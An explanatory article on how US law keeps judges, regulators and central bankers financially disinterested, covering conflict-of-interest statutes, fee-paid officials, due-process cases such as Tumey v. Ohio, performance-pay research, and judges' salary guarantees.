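# Fixed salaries, tenure and trading bans for judges, regulators and central bankers

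## How a public decision-maker is kept financially disinterested

Judges, safety regulators and central bankers regularly make decisions worth large sums to other people. Legal systems try to keep them *financially disinterested*, meaning that their decisions don't affect their own finances. No single law does this in the United States. The Constitution protects the pay of federal judges, criminal and tax statutes govern what other officials do about their investments, and individual agencies add their own rules.

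When an electricity company applies for a reactor licence, a reviewer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses American nuclear plants, has to judge whether the design is safe. The reviewer could have a personal stake in the decision in several ways. The government might pay the reviewer a fee for every licence granted, or a bonus for quick work. The reviewer might already own shares in the company, or buy some the week before the announcement. The company might suggest that it could offer the reviewer a job in a few years. Or the reviewer might want to keep the present job and know that senior officials want the reactor built.

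| How the decision could pay | Main tools against it |
|---|---|
| A fee per case, or a bonus for the right result | Fixed salary; a ban on pay from outside |
| Keeping the job by pleasing someone | Tenure: a long or lifelong term, with for-cause removal protection (dismissal only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct) |
| Shares already owned | Prohibited holdings (investments an official may not own at all, whatever cases the official handles); divestiture (selling or giving up an investment to end a conflict); recusal (stepping aside from one decision because of a personal interest in it) |
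| A trade made in advance | Blackout periods (days around a decision in which officials may not trade); pre-clearance (an ethics officer's approval before a trade) |
| A later job | Recusal during job talks; limits on what former officials may do |

Fixed salaries and tenure protect officials from pressure by whoever pays or appoints them, while bans on holdings and trading keep officials' own investments from influencing their decisions. Neither can replace the other, because a judge with a guaranteed salary and life tenure can still own shares in the defendant, and a regulator whose savings are all in Treasury bonds can still lose their job over an unwelcome decision.

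Federal law largely separates conflicts created by outside interests from incentives created by an official's own pay. The main conflict-of-interest statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, is aimed at investments and outside interests. *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), in the Code of Federal Regulations, exempts most interests that come from a federal salary. In its examples, a budget official may work hard for a merit bonus without any conflict, and an employee may study whether to privatise an entire supply service, including the employee's own post. The exemption does not let officials make determinations that individually or specially affect their own pay or benefits. Nor does it let them decide, request or recommend anything that specially affects the federal pay or benefits of a spouse, a business partner or anyone else whose interests the statute counts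 alongside their own. An analyst may ask for a promotion, but may not recommend one for her general partner. Protection against a badly designed bonus must therefore come mainly from how an agency sets pay.

Section 209 of the U.S. Code's title on *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime for an official to accept outside pay that supplements a federal salary for official work, or for anyone to provide it. The section makes a sizeable exception by letting a new official stay in a former employer's pension or stock bonus plan, but § 208 of the same title still applies to any interest the plan creates.

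The limits on later jobs restrict former officials from representing others before the government, but generally don't restrict where they work. An official who reviewed an electricity company, for example, can generally take a job there. Former officials may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter they personally worked on. For matters that were only under their responsibility, the ban lasts two years. Former senior officials may not approach their old agency on any matter for one year, or for two years if they were among the most senior.

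Disclosure supports all the other tools but does not remove any financial interest. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Executive Branch Financial Disclosure, Qualified Trusts, and Certificates of Divestiture* (2018) requires senior officials to file a public report every year and to report individual trades within 30 days of learning of them, and at most 45 days after the trade. More junior officials in sensitive posts file confidentially. An ethics officer can use the reports to spot a conflict before an assignment begins. The reports are less effective against a well-timed trade, because an official can file six weeks after profiting from it.

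### The federal conflict-of-interest statute

Section 208 makes it a crime for officials to take part in government business that affects their own finances. A prosecutor does not have to prove a bribe, a biased decision or a profit. The U.S. Code's *Penalties and injunctions* sets a maximum of one year in prison, or five years if the violation is willful, and allows a fine in either case. Prosecutions are rare. By August 2026, the tracking service TRAC showed two for the fiscal year then under way, beside its copy of the U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009). That number is about equally consistent with good compliance and weak enforcement.

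The statute applies to officers and employees of the executive branch, the independent agencies and the District of Columbia. Since 1977 it has also applied to the directors, officers and staff of the regional Federal Reserve Banks. It covers "special Government employees" too, the temporary experts who serve no more than 130 days in a year. It does not cover judges or members of Congress. For those it covers, several elements must be present together.

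An official participates **personally** by acting directly or by closely supervising a subordinate who does. Participation is **substantial** if it matters to the outcome, even if it does not decide it. A recommendation, advice or a single approval at a critical step can be enough, but peripheral work is not. In an example from the regulations, a personnel specialist owns $20,000 of stock in a company that her agency is investigating for fraud. She may tell the investigators how many people they can hire, because staffing numbers are peripheral to the investigation.

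The "particular matter" element has the largest consequences. A particular matter is a decision focused on specific persons or an identifiable class of them, as opposed to broad policy. A contract, a licence application or a prosecution clearly qualifies. A regulation that applies only to meat-packing plants also qualifies, because those companies form an identifiable class, but a safety regulation for every employer in the country does not. A proposal for general health-care reform is too broad, but writing the rules for a section of it that caps drug prices is a particular matter, because pharmaceutical companies are clearly the target.

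The reasoning behind the line seems to be that a decision affecting everybody gives no single official a distinctive reason to favor one outcome. That holds for most civil servants, but it is less convincing when a broad decision moves markets and the official has a large portfolio. This reasoning is also why the statute did not cover the Federal Reserve's emergency monetary policy in 2020.

A decision's effect on an official's financial interest is direct if a close causal link connects the two, and predictable if the possibility is real and not speculative. The size of the gain or loss does not matter. An effect that occurs only through the general economy does not count. In one example from the regulations, an engineer at the Environmental Protection Agency used to work for a large waste company and will receive a fixed pension of $500 a month from it. He may inspect the company under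 this statute because nothing suggests that an inspection would affect its ability to pay him. The answer could easily be different if he held shares in the company.

An official's known financial interests may include stock, land, a debt, a salary or a job offer. For example, a Bureau of Land Management employee who owns a plot next to federal land has a financial interest in whether the bureau leases the federal land to a mining company, if the lease would raise the plot's value.

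An official is treated as having the financial interests of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, any organisation that the official serves as director, trustee or employee, and anyone with whom the official is negotiating about a job. For example, a regulator whose young children inherit shares in an appliance maker cannot work on a recall of its products without an exemption or a waiver. The interests of adult children do not count, and a spouse's ordinary salary usually creates no interest unless the decision would affect the salary or the job.

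Suppose the reactor reviewer's spouse owns $20,000 of the applicant's stock. The application is a particular matter, the safety evaluation is a substantial part of it, and approval would directly affect the company's finances. The reviewer must stay out of the matter unless an exemption or a waiver applies, or the couple sells the stock.

An official recuses by not participating in the matter. The official should tell whoever assigns the work, but in most cases need not put anything in writing. This procedure is perhaps too simple, since a recusal may leave little trace. It also leaves the agency with one fewer reviewer. The agency can order the official to sell the asset if the same conflict would keep coming up or is serious enough to interfere with the official's duties.

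### Small holdings and waivers

The Office of Government Ethics, which writes the ethics rules for the executive branch, has exempted interests it considers too small or too remote to matter. Officials may work on a matter with named parties if they, their spouses and their minor children together own no more than $15,000 of publicly traded securities in the companies affected. The limit is $25,000 if the holdings include affected companies that are not parties, such as a competitor of the applicant. For general rules aimed at an industry, the limits are $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 across all of them.

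The rules are looser for funds. An official may own any amount of a diversified mutual fund and still decide matters affecting the companies in it. Holdings in funds that concentrate on one industry are exempt only if the official and their family have no more than $50,000 in total in the affected funds in that sector.

The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the basic ceiling from $5,000 to $15,000, and it was still $15,000 in July 2026. The ceiling applies to the family's combined holdings, so a couple with $8,000 each in a bidder for a government contract is over it. An official whose $14,000 of stock rises to $17,500 halfway through a project is also over it, once the official knows of the rise.

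These ceilings are easy to apply because they depend only on the value of what an official owns, but that value is a rough proxy for what the official could gain. A routine contract will hardly change the value of $15,000 of stock in a giant conglomerate, while the same holding in a company with one product could double in value or become worthless after a single approval decision. Some agencies instead ban their staff from owning any amount of certain listed securities. An official who breaks such a ban cannot rely on the small-holding exemption.

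An official whose holdings exceed the ceilings can ask for a waiver, and the test depends on the post. For an ordinary official, the person responsible for the appointment must find that the interest is "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. Relevant factors include the value of the holding, its share of the official's wealth and how much discretion the job involves. For a temporary expert on an advisory committee, the appointing official may instead certify that the government's need for the expert outweighs the potential conflict. This second test is much more permissive, since it can allow a large conflict if the expert is hard enough to replace.

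An official must receive either waiver in writing before acting. Agencies release copies on request, with some information withheld. Testimony to the official's good character does not count in decisions on the ordinary waiver.

### Selling without an immediate tax bill

An official who is ordered to sell an asset normally owes capital gains tax on any profit. A certificate of divestiture, issued by the Office of Government Ethics, lets the official defer that tax when ethics rules require the sale. Under the U.S. Code's *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements*, the official has 60 days from the sale to put the proceeds into permitted property, which means US government bonds or diversified funds.

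The NRC's *Overview of the Prohibited Securities Rule and Certificates of Divestiture* (2021) illustrates a request for a certificate with the example of a newly appointed reactor inspector who owns 250 shares of the electricity company Exelon. If the inspector paid $4,000 for the shares and sells them for $10,000, a 15 percent tax on the $6,000 gain would be $900. With a certificate, the inspector owes nothing at the time of sale if all $10,000 is reinvested in a diversified fund. If only $9,000 is reinvested, the remaining $1,000 is taxable immediately. Tax on the rest of the gain is only postponed, because the fund is later taxed as if it had been bought for the shares' original price. If the inspector reinvests the full $10,000 and later sells the fund for $12,000, the taxable gain is $8,000.

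A certificate is a modest convenience for an inspector with 250 shares. Without one, though, someone entering government with a $10 million gain would owe $2 million at once on a forced sale taxed at 20 percent, and might well turn down the job. Attracting qualified people is one of the scheme's purposes under the regulations.

Officials qualify for the tax deferral only if they get the certificate before selling, so a nominee who sells promptly to look cooperative loses the benefit. Temporary experts are not eligible, though the U.S. Code does extend the relief to federal judges. The deferral covers only capital gains, so an official who got shares by exercising an employer's stock options must pay tax as usual on any profit the law treats as ordinary income.

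### Actual conflicts and apparent ones

An official has an actual conflict under § 208 when all the elements of the statute are present. An appearance of conflict is broader, and exists under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personal and business relationships* (2025) when a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question the official's impartiality. This standard of conduct covers much of what § 208 leaves out, but breaching it is not in itself a crime.

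The rule covers, for example, dealings with anyone the official worked for in the past year, even if no financial tie remains, and dealings with the employers of parents and adult children. A defence official who tests aircraft electronics may carry on after an adult child joins the manufacturer's human resources department, since the child's work has nothing to do with the contract. But an official testing a jet engine should reconsider taking part if a lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it, even though no money passes between them.

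An agency can authorise an official to continue despite an appearance problem if the government's interest in having that person do the work outweighs the doubt. It might, for example, let a tax auditor whose child takes a management job at the audited company finish a nearly complete audit that others will review. The agency cannot use this power to excuse an actual conflict, which needs an exemption or a waiver under § 208.

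An official can also fail the appearance test without breaking any law. Carroll (2024) reached this conclusion about a Reserve Bank president who had traded shares during 2020, in *Report of Investigation on the Closing of 22-0030-I Reserve Bank Trading Activity*, an inquiry by the Federal Reserve's inspector general (its internal watchdog).

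## Judges and officials paid by the case, and the move to fixed salaries

For much of the nineteenth century, American governments paid many of their officials by the task. Prosecutors collected a fee for each conviction, tax collectors kept a percentage of the evaded taxes they uncovered, and court clerks charged immigrants for making them citizens. The legal historian Parrillo explains how this ended in *Against the Profit Motive* (2013), which he summarises in *The Banishment of the Profit Motive from American Government* (2014).

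The book separates payments for services that people wanted from payments for actions they would resist. Parrillo calls the first kind *facilitative payments*. Someone applying for citizenship, a pension or a homestead (a grant of federal land to a settler) usually paid the official directly. A *bounty* rewarded an official for acting against someone, for example by collecting a tax or winning a conviction. Ariens (2014) points out in a review, also titled *Against the Profit Motive*, that the government usually paid the bounty.

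Facilitative payments made officials helpful. An applicant could pay a little extra to get faster service or to get around a technical problem with a form. Fee-paid clerks naturalised immigrants much faster and more willingly than the salaried examiners who replaced them. Poor applicants could often afford the fees, since many officials preferred handling more cases to charging more for each one.

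Only the official could grant the land or the citizenship, so he could overcharge for it. Officials who lived on fees could also keep the government running without money voted by the legislature. Between about 1775 and 1850, lawmakers increasingly fixed the price of each service by statute. The price lists could not keep up with the growth of official business, so officials and applicants kept striking private bargains, which now counted as corrupt. Lawmakers eventually found it easier to ban the payments and give officials a salary.

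Fee-paid officials also treated applicants as customers and interpreted the law in their favour, and opposition to this grew around 1900. The practice was politically sustainable only while applicants were the dominant organised group. Nativists, who wanted fewer immigrants, and conservationists, who wanted to keep public land, lobbied for salaried officials who could refuse an application without losing money. A reactor reviewer who earned a fee for every licence granted would have much the same incentive as the old naturalisation clerks.

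### Bounties and public trust

Bounties had a different purpose, which was to get unpopular laws enforced. In the early nineteenth century, most law enforcers were neighbours serving part-time for little or no pay, and this worked as long as the community agreed with the laws. By the middle of the century, legislatures were imposing high tariffs, new taxes and bans on alcohol that many communities opposed. Neighbours would not enforce these laws, so lawmakers offered bounties to officials who would.

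The bounties produced plenty of enforcement but also hostility. A Cato Institute review of the book describes how merchants who had complied willingly turned to evasion after customs officers began to receive a share of the penalties they imposed. In Birmingham, Alabama, police officers whose pay depended partly on arrests picked up many Black workers for offences such as gambling. Local employers eventually got the payments abolished because their workers were leaving for places where the police bothered them less.

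According to Parrillo, lawmakers concluded that bounties did not reduce resistance to unpopular laws and may well have increased it. People are more willing to obey an official who seems to have nothing to gain, so the salary was partly a way of winning public trust. Just after the Spanish-American War, for example, Congress abolished the prize money that sailors had long earned for captured ships. Many Americans feared at the time that a larger navy would go looking for profitable conflicts. This history is better evidence of what lawmakers believed than of whether compliance rose. Parrillo relies on modern research for the psychological mechanism.

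An older explanation, associated with the sociologist Max Weber, treats salaries as one part of a bureaucracy in which officials spend secure careers climbing a hierarchy. Parrillo finds that it fits America poorly, because officials there often got salaries without secure careers or a hierarchy to climb. District attorneys, for example, lost their fees but still had to win an election every few years. The Cato Institute's reviewer objects that such prosecutors still seek personal gain, by pursuing high-profile cases that could help them win higher office. That seems right, and it is a reason to treat tenure as a separate protection, though not much of a reason to bring back payment by conviction.

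Parrillo argues that the pressures that led to salaries applied especially, and sometimes only, to public offices, which hold monopolies, control scarce public resources and need the public's cooperation. This history therefore gives weaker support to flat pay inside a private company.

### A judge who earned $12 per conviction

In 1927 at least seven states still allowed some minor judges to collect their fees only from defendants they convicted. That year the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Tumey v. Ohio* that this violated the constitutional guarantee of due process.

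The case came from North College Hill, an Ohio village of 1,104 people. Its mayor, Pugh, sat without a jury and could try alcohol offences committed anywhere in the surrounding county, which included Cincinnati and had more than half a million residents. On top of his regular salary, he received $12 in costs from a defendant he convicted and nothing from one he acquitted. He convicted a man named Tumey of possessing liquor, fined him $100 and ordered him jailed until he paid the fine and costs.

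At $12 per conviction, Mayor Pugh would earn $1,200 for convicting 100 defendants. Acquitting 20 of them would cost him $240. He was making about $100 a month from these cases, so that is more than two months of his fee income. The village kept half of every fine, and the minimum fine was $100, so the same 20 acquittals would cost it at least $1,000.

The deputies who gathered evidence received 15 percent of each fine, and the prosecuting lawyer received 10 percent. Between May 11 and December 31, 1923, the court collected more than $20,000 in fines. Pugh received $696.35, equivalent to about 58 convictions at $12 each.

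The U.S. Supreme Court asked whether the system offered "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to convict on too little evidence, not whether Pugh was actually biased. Under this test, it did not matter that some mayors would ignore $12, that the evidence against Tumey was strong or that he had received the minimum fine. The Court allowed that an interest too small to influence anyone might not disqualify a judge. It also accepted that a state may reward informers for results, because they do not decide the case.

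The Court treated Pugh's official motive to raise money for the village as a second ground for disqualifying him, separate from his personal interest in the fees. As mayor, he was also responsible for the village's finances. When a majority of its voters signed a petition against the "Liquor Court", he answered that he would keep it going if the village needed the money.

### When the money goes to the institution

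The second ground left unclear how closely a judge must be tied to the fines to be disqualified. A year later, in *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a mayor to try liquor cases even though the fines went into the general fund that paid him. His salary was the same whether he convicted or acquitted. He also had no executive duties and was only one of five commissioners who controlled the city's spending, so the Court considered his interest too remote.

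In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result for a mayor who tried traffic offences. He also ran the village, and fines and fees from his court supplied 37 to 51 percent of the village's budget. The defendant could have had a completely new trial in another court, but the Court held that he was entitled to an impartial judge the first time.

In *Caliste v. Cantrell* (2019), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, applied the rule to bail. Harry Cantrell, a magistrate in New Orleans, set release conditions for 100 to 150 arrested people a week and required about half of them to post a money bond. Almost everyone who posted one bought it from a commercial company. State law sent 1.8 percent of the bond's value to a fund for the court's expenses.

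One of the plaintiffs, Adrian Caliste, faced bail of $5,000 on two misdemeanour charges. His bond earned the fund $90. He needed more than $600 to buy it, and spent over two weeks in jail before he could raise the money. If Cantrell had released him without a money bond, the fund would have received nothing.

None of this money went to Cantrell personally. The fund did not pay judges' salaries, but it paid for secretaries, law clerks, court reporters, supplies and travel, at more than $250,000 per judge. Bond fees funded 20 to 25 percent of its spending. Cantrell was one of the 13 judges who controlled it. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that a judge without staff has more work and may struggle to do the job at all, a serious matter for someone who must win re-election. It found that his two roles, raising the money and helping to spend it, violated due process.

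Six days earlier, in *Cain v. White*, another panel of the Fifth Circuit (2019) had ruled against judges of the same trial court over fines and fees imposed after conviction. Those fines and fees supplied about another quarter of the fund's income. Louisiana later passed a law intended to remove the conflicts, the New Orleans radio station WWNO reported.

*Ward* and *Caliste* establish that a fixed salary is not always enough to ensure impartiality if the decision-maker is also responsible for a budget that depends on the decisions. The rulings do not forbid every court to benefit from fines. Federal judges, whose salaries the Constitution guarantees, also impose fines, but they have no say in how the government spends the money and notice no effect on their own offices. The courts have not set a percentage at which an institution's interest becomes too large.

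### Fees that do not depend on the verdict

One possible remedy is to pay the judge the same fee whether the defendant is convicted or acquitted. After *Tumey*, the Ohio Attorney General concluded that justices of the peace (minor local judges) who received this kind of flat fee from the county in wildlife cases had no personal interest in the result.

But a fee per case still gives a judge a reason to attract cases, and usually only one side decides where to bring them. In Mississippi, the income of justices of the peace depended on how many cases police officers and creditors filed with them. A justice who often ruled against the officers and creditors could expect fewer cases. The Fifth Circuit struck down this system in *Brown v. Vance* (1981), as it recalled in *Caliste*, again without requiring proof that any judge had favored one side to get more cases.

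England offers a rough test of whether paying judges by the case affects their rulings. English judges earned fees from each case until reforms that began in 1799, and plaintiffs could often choose among several courts. Adam Smith thought that competition for business had made the courts quick and impartial. Klerman (2007), in *Jurisdictional Competition and the Evolution of the Common Law*, argues that this competition made the courts favour plaintiffs, and tests the claim on leading contract and injury cases cited by modern scholars. Plaintiffs did well in 69 percent of 302 cases from 1600 to 1798 and in 57 percent of 203 cases from 1800 to 1872.

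The drop is in the predicted direction, but the evidence is only moderately strong. The share had already fallen to 54 percent in the last quarter-century before the reform, and Klerman attributes that earlier fall largely to nine cases from a single court. Another statute, in 1825, took fees away from two chief judges and had no clear effect, perhaps because each sat with three colleagues. A separate comparison of ordinary reported cases was mostly inconclusive.

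### The economic argument for flat pay

Fees and bounties reward what someone can count. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why an employer might prefer a flat wage even for people who respond strongly to incentives. In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. The employer sets pay by the formula:

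pay = salary + rate × measured output

Higher pay for a measured task encourages work on that task, but it can also draw effort away from other work. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative thinking. Ariens describes a case at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where some staff earned bonuses for meeting performance targets while some veterans failed to receive timely care. A contract tying a central banker's pay to inflation could have the same weakness if it left out the bank's other aims.

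Suppose the reactor reviewer spends *c* hours a week looking for design flaws and *r* hours writing reports, at one report an hour. Nobody can measure *c*. The work is worth *c × r* dollars to the public, so checking and reporting are each worthless without the other. On a flat salary, the reviewer willingly works 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how they are divided between the two tasks. Working *T* hours instead has a personal cost of (*T* − 40)²/2 dollars.

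With a flat salary, the agency can ask for the best split, which is 20 hours on each task. If it adds a bonus of $5 per report, each hour spent checking for flaws costs the reviewer $5 in lost bonus, so the reviewer stops checking. The reviewer also works longer, until the cost of another hour, *T* − 40, reaches $5, which happens at 45 hours.

| Bonus per report | Hours checking | Reports written | Value to the public |
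|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | $400 |
| $1 | 0 | 41 | $0 |
| $5 | 0 | 45 | $0 |

The agency's statistics would show that output had more than doubled. Penalizing each report would not help either, because the reviewer would then spend every hour checking and write nothing.

The example is extreme because an hour of checking and an hour of writing are equally tiring, so the smallest bonus moves all of the effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive a more general formula for an employee who does some of both tasks. If the employee doesn't mind uncertain pay, it reduces to:

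best rate = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value of a little extra measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little extra unmeasured work. C₁₂ is how much harder one task becomes when the employee does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder the unmeasured task becomes as the employee does more of it. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both $10 and C₂₂ is 1. If C₁₂ is also 1, the tasks compete completely for the employee's effort and the best rate is zero. If C₁₂ is 0.5, the best rate is $5, and if it is 0, the best rate is $10. If writing reports makes it easier to spot flaws, C₁₂ is negative, and at −0.5 the best rate is $15.

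The case for flat pay fails when the tasks support each other, and it weakens if the employer can measure quality well or split the job. An agency could pay one person by the number of applications checked for missing pages and another a flat salary to judge safety. The case also depends on who owns the business. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to franchisees' stake in the restaurant's long-term value, which makes them less likely to neglect what sales figures don't measure. A safety regulator has no comparable stake in the harm that a bad decision causes.

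The model also supports strict limits on outside income. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should restrict outside activities most when the main job is hard to measure, so a bureaucrat on a fixed wage should face tighter limits than a salesperson on commission. In the example, a reviewer on a flat salary is indifferent between checking and writing, so even a small payment from an electricity company, or a small holding of its shares, could determine which the reviewer chooses.

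### Whether flat pay weakens effort

The result also depends on the reviewer being willing to work 40 hours without a bonus. If the reviewer did very little work for flat pay, a distorted incentive might be better than none, and there is good evidence that public officials respond to performance pay.

Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2015), in *Tax Farming Redux*, ran a field experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, that randomly assigned 482 property tax units to one of three performance-pay schemes for collectors or to a control group. After two years, the units with performance pay had collected about 10 percent more revenue than the controls, which meant 46 percent faster revenue growth. The scheme that rewarded revenue alone produced the largest increase, about 14 percent.

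This is strong evidence that officials on flat pay can work less hard than they could. But most property owners in the areas with performance pay paid no more tax and reported higher bribes. Khan and colleagues suggest that the scheme strengthened the collectors' bargaining position, because a collector who now earned more from a correct assessment could demand a larger bribe for not making one. A government interested only in revenue might accept that trade-off, but it would be much worse for a safety agency.

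Spain tried performance pay for judges. *Formula over Function?* (Contini, Mohr and Velicogna, 2014) describes a system that gave judges points for each case they concluded, based on the type of case and not on the quality of the decision. From 2004, judges who exceeded the standard by more than 20 percent received a 5 percent bonus. In a civil court of first instance the standard was 1,320 points a year, so the bonus began at 1,584. A judge could reach that total with 132 large claims at 12 points each, or with about 1,130 oral proceedings at 1.4 points each.

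*Performance Pay and Judicial Production*, by Bagues and Esteve-Volart, examines a bonus scheme for judges. Total output rose by 7 percent between early 2003 and late 2005, while costs rose by 2 percent. These figures suggest that the scheme worked, though a comparison over time cannot rule out other causes. The number of judges just above the bonus threshold increased, but the number producing more than 160 percent of the standard fell by about a quarter. These judges had no financial reason to slow down, and the paper suggests that the bonus may have weakened their motivation to work for its own sake.

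Doménech Pascual (2008), in *The Pernicious Influence of Judicial Performance Incentives on Judges' Decisions*, argues that some judges also gamed the points, and offers some evidence that the scheme influenced their decisions as well as their speed. Spain's Supreme Court struck the scheme down in 2006, partly because it violated the judiciary's financial independence. A revised version in 2008 added a 3 percent bonus for judges who merely met the standard. Contini and colleagues report that more judges then finished just above 100 percent of the standard and fewer just above 120 percent.

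Other research suggests judges don't need a bonus to work. *Intrinsic Motivation in Public Service* examined all 1,636 judges who served on American state supreme courts between 1947 and 1994, and found behaviour consistent with wanting to write good decisions and caring more about quality than quantity. A study by Voigt and El-Bialy, summarised by the think tank IREF, found that judges' pay made no difference to court performance, whether it was fixed or tied to results. Supreme court judges are an unusually favourable case, though, because they hold prestigious posts and sign their opinions in public. A reactor reviewer may spend years on careful work that nobody outside the agency reads.

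## Federal judges' guaranteed salaries and life tenure

A fixed salary gives a judge no reward for convicting, but someone still sets the salary and decides whether the judge keeps the job. Article III of the US Constitution limits both powers over federal judges. It says that they hold office "during good Behaviour" and receive pay "which shall not be diminished during their Continuance in Office", a guarantee lawyers call the Compensation Clause. Good behaviour amounts in practice to life tenure, because the only way to remove a federal judge is for the House of Representatives to impeach and the Senate to convict.

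### From the Act of Settlement to Article III

Both guarantees come from England, where the Stuart kings had abused their power over the courts. In the Act of Settlement of 1701, Parliament provided that judges would serve during good behaviour and that the law would fix their salaries. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court described this as the earliest statute to recognise that courts cannot be independent of someone who controls their judges' tenure and pay. A statute in 1760 added that a judge's salary would not fall while the judge held office.

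Judges in the American colonies originally had the same protection. In 1761 the king changed their terms so that they served only as long as he pleased. One of the grievances in the Declaration of Independence is that he had made judges "dependent on his Will alone" for their jobs and salaries.

The delegates who wrote the Constitution in 1787 agreed that Congress must not be able to cut a judge's pay, but they disagreed about raises, as *Taxation, Compensation, and Judicial Independence* (Entin and Jensen, 2006) recounts. The first draft would have stopped Congress from changing a sitting judge's pay in either direction. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania wanted to allow increases, since circumstances would change over a long career. James Madison objected that judges who hoped for a raise might defer to Congress, perhaps while leading members of Congress had cases before them. He suggested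 protecting salaries from inflation by tying them to the price of wheat. Morris replied that a country's standard of living could change even if the value of wheat did not. The convention sided with Morris by six states to two.

Madison tried again in August. George Mason supported him, suggesting that Congress could offer higher salaries to new judges and leave sitting judges on their old pay. Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina thought it would look bad for newcomers to earn more than their seniors. Morris added that sitting judges could resign and accept reappointment at the higher rate. The convention also voted down a compromise that would have delayed any raise for three years.

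Congress may raise judges' pay but not cut it, which lets it respond to inflation but also leaves it some influence over judges. The president's pay cannot change during a term. A salary fixed for four years is unlikely to become inadequate, but a judge might serve for forty.

Alexander Hamilton defended judges' life tenure and guaranteed salaries in *The Federalist*, the essays that urged Americans to ratify the Constitution. In No. 78 he argued that the courts were by far the weakest branch of government, because the executive controls the use of force and the legislature controls spending, while judges have only their judgment. Yet judges must refuse to enforce laws that violate the Constitution, which means defying the branches that could most easily hurt them. In No. 79 he wrote that, after permanent office, fixed pay does the most to protect judges' independence, because "a power over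 a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will."

Life tenure and a guaranteed salary would each be weak without the other. If Congress could cut a judge's salary to a dollar a year, it could pressure the judge to resign without needing the power to dismiss.

### Raises cancelled before and after they took effect

The Constitution does not define a cut in judges' pay, and inflation in the 1970s forced the courts to define one. From 1975, a statute provided for federal judges to get a raise every October, equal to the average percentage raise for ordinary civil servants. In each of the next four years Congress passed a law to stop or reduce the raise for judges and other senior officials. A group of federal trial judges sued, and their case became *United States v. Will*.

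| Raise due on October 1 | Size | President signed the law against it | Supreme Court's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 4.8% | October 1, 1976 | Unconstitutional |
| 1977 | 7.1% | July 11, 1977 | Valid |
| 1978 | 5.5% | September 30, 1978 | Valid |
| 1979 | 12.9% | October 12, 1979 | Unconstitutional |

The U.S. Supreme Court held that a raise becomes part of a judge's pay when it takes effect, so Congress may cancel it only before then. The 1976 law came hours too late, because the raise had taken effect at the start of the day on which the president signed the law. The 1978 law was enacted the day before that year's raise was due to take effect.

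The 1979 raise was so large because the previous year's law had only postponed the 5.5 percent raise, which now came on top of a new 7 percent raise. Congress tried to limit the total to 5.5 percent but acted 11 days too late. For a trial judge earning $54,500, the difference was about $4,000 a year.

The government argued that the freezes were harmless because they also applied to members of Congress and senior executive officials. The Court rejected this, holding that the clause forbids any direct reduction in judges' salaries, including one that also applies to other officials. It also held that a promised raise is not yet salary, because otherwise the courts could force Congress to carry out spending plans it had since abandoned.

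This rule is easy to apply, but it has little to do with how much pressure a law puts on judges, because cancelling a raise on September 30 costs a judge as much as cancelling it on October 1.

Every federal judge, including the justices who decided the case, had a financial interest in *Will*, so ordinary recusal rules would have disqualified all of them. The Court relied on the Rule of Necessity, under which a judge with a personal interest must still hear a case if nobody else can. English judges had applied the rule by 1430, when they let the Chancellor of Oxford decide a case to which he was a party. Entin and Jensen discuss the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule's argument that courts should interpret the Compensation Clause narrowly because judges gain from a broad reading. His concern is fair, although the justices in *Will* ruled against their own interest for two of the four years at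 issue.

### Taxes on judges' salaries

In 1920 the Supreme Court exempted sitting judges from the federal income tax on the ground that it reduced their pay. Other courts and legal scholars widely criticised the decision, and the Court largely abandoned it in *O'Malley v. Woodrough* (1939). Joseph Woodrough, who became a federal appeals judge in 1933, owed $631.60 in income tax on his $12,500 salary. The Court held that a general tax on everyone's income is not a cut in judges' pay, because judges are citizens and must share the cost of government. Justice Butler dissented, pointing out that the judge was receiving $52.63 a month less than the salary Congress had set.

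Woodrough took office after Congress had made new judges' salaries taxable, so he knew his pay would be taxed. In *United States v. Hatter* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether judges already serving when a tax began could be made to pay it. The case concerned two taxes that Congress extended to federal employees in the early 1980s. The first funded Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, and took between 1.30 and 1.45 percent of salary. The Court upheld it because judges paid it on the same terms as other federal employees and most other citizens.

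The second tax, which paid for the public pension scheme Social Security, fell more heavily on judges than on other federal employees. About 96 percent of existing federal employees could choose whether to join, and nearly all the rest could reduce their contributions to another pension by the amount of the new tax. Judges had a pension that required no contributions, so they could not offset the tax and had to pay about $2,000 a year more. Most would get little in return, since 95 percent of active judges had already qualified for Social Security through earlier jobs. The Court ruled that Congress could not collect this tax from judges who had been in office when it was introduced.

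The U.S. Supreme Court said that a violation did not require proof that Congress wanted to punish or influence the judges, which nobody had shown. It also held that a general pay rise in 1984 had not repaired the violation. If Congress cut one group of judges' pay by 20 percent and later raised everyone's by 30 percent, the first group would still be 20 percent behind.

Entin and Jensen think the Court was wrong about Social Security. They argue that the clause exists to keep judges independent, not to protect their take-home pay, and that this tax did not threaten their independence. It probably did not, but a guarantee that applied only when judges could prove a hostile motive would be hard to enforce, because Congress rarely writes such motives down.

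### How inflation cuts a salary that cannot fall

The guarantee covers the number of dollars in a salary and not what they will buy. Suppose a judge earns $200,000, Congress grants no raises for ten years, and prices rise by 3 percent a year. The salary's value in today's money is then:

$200,000 / 1.03¹⁰ = about $148,800

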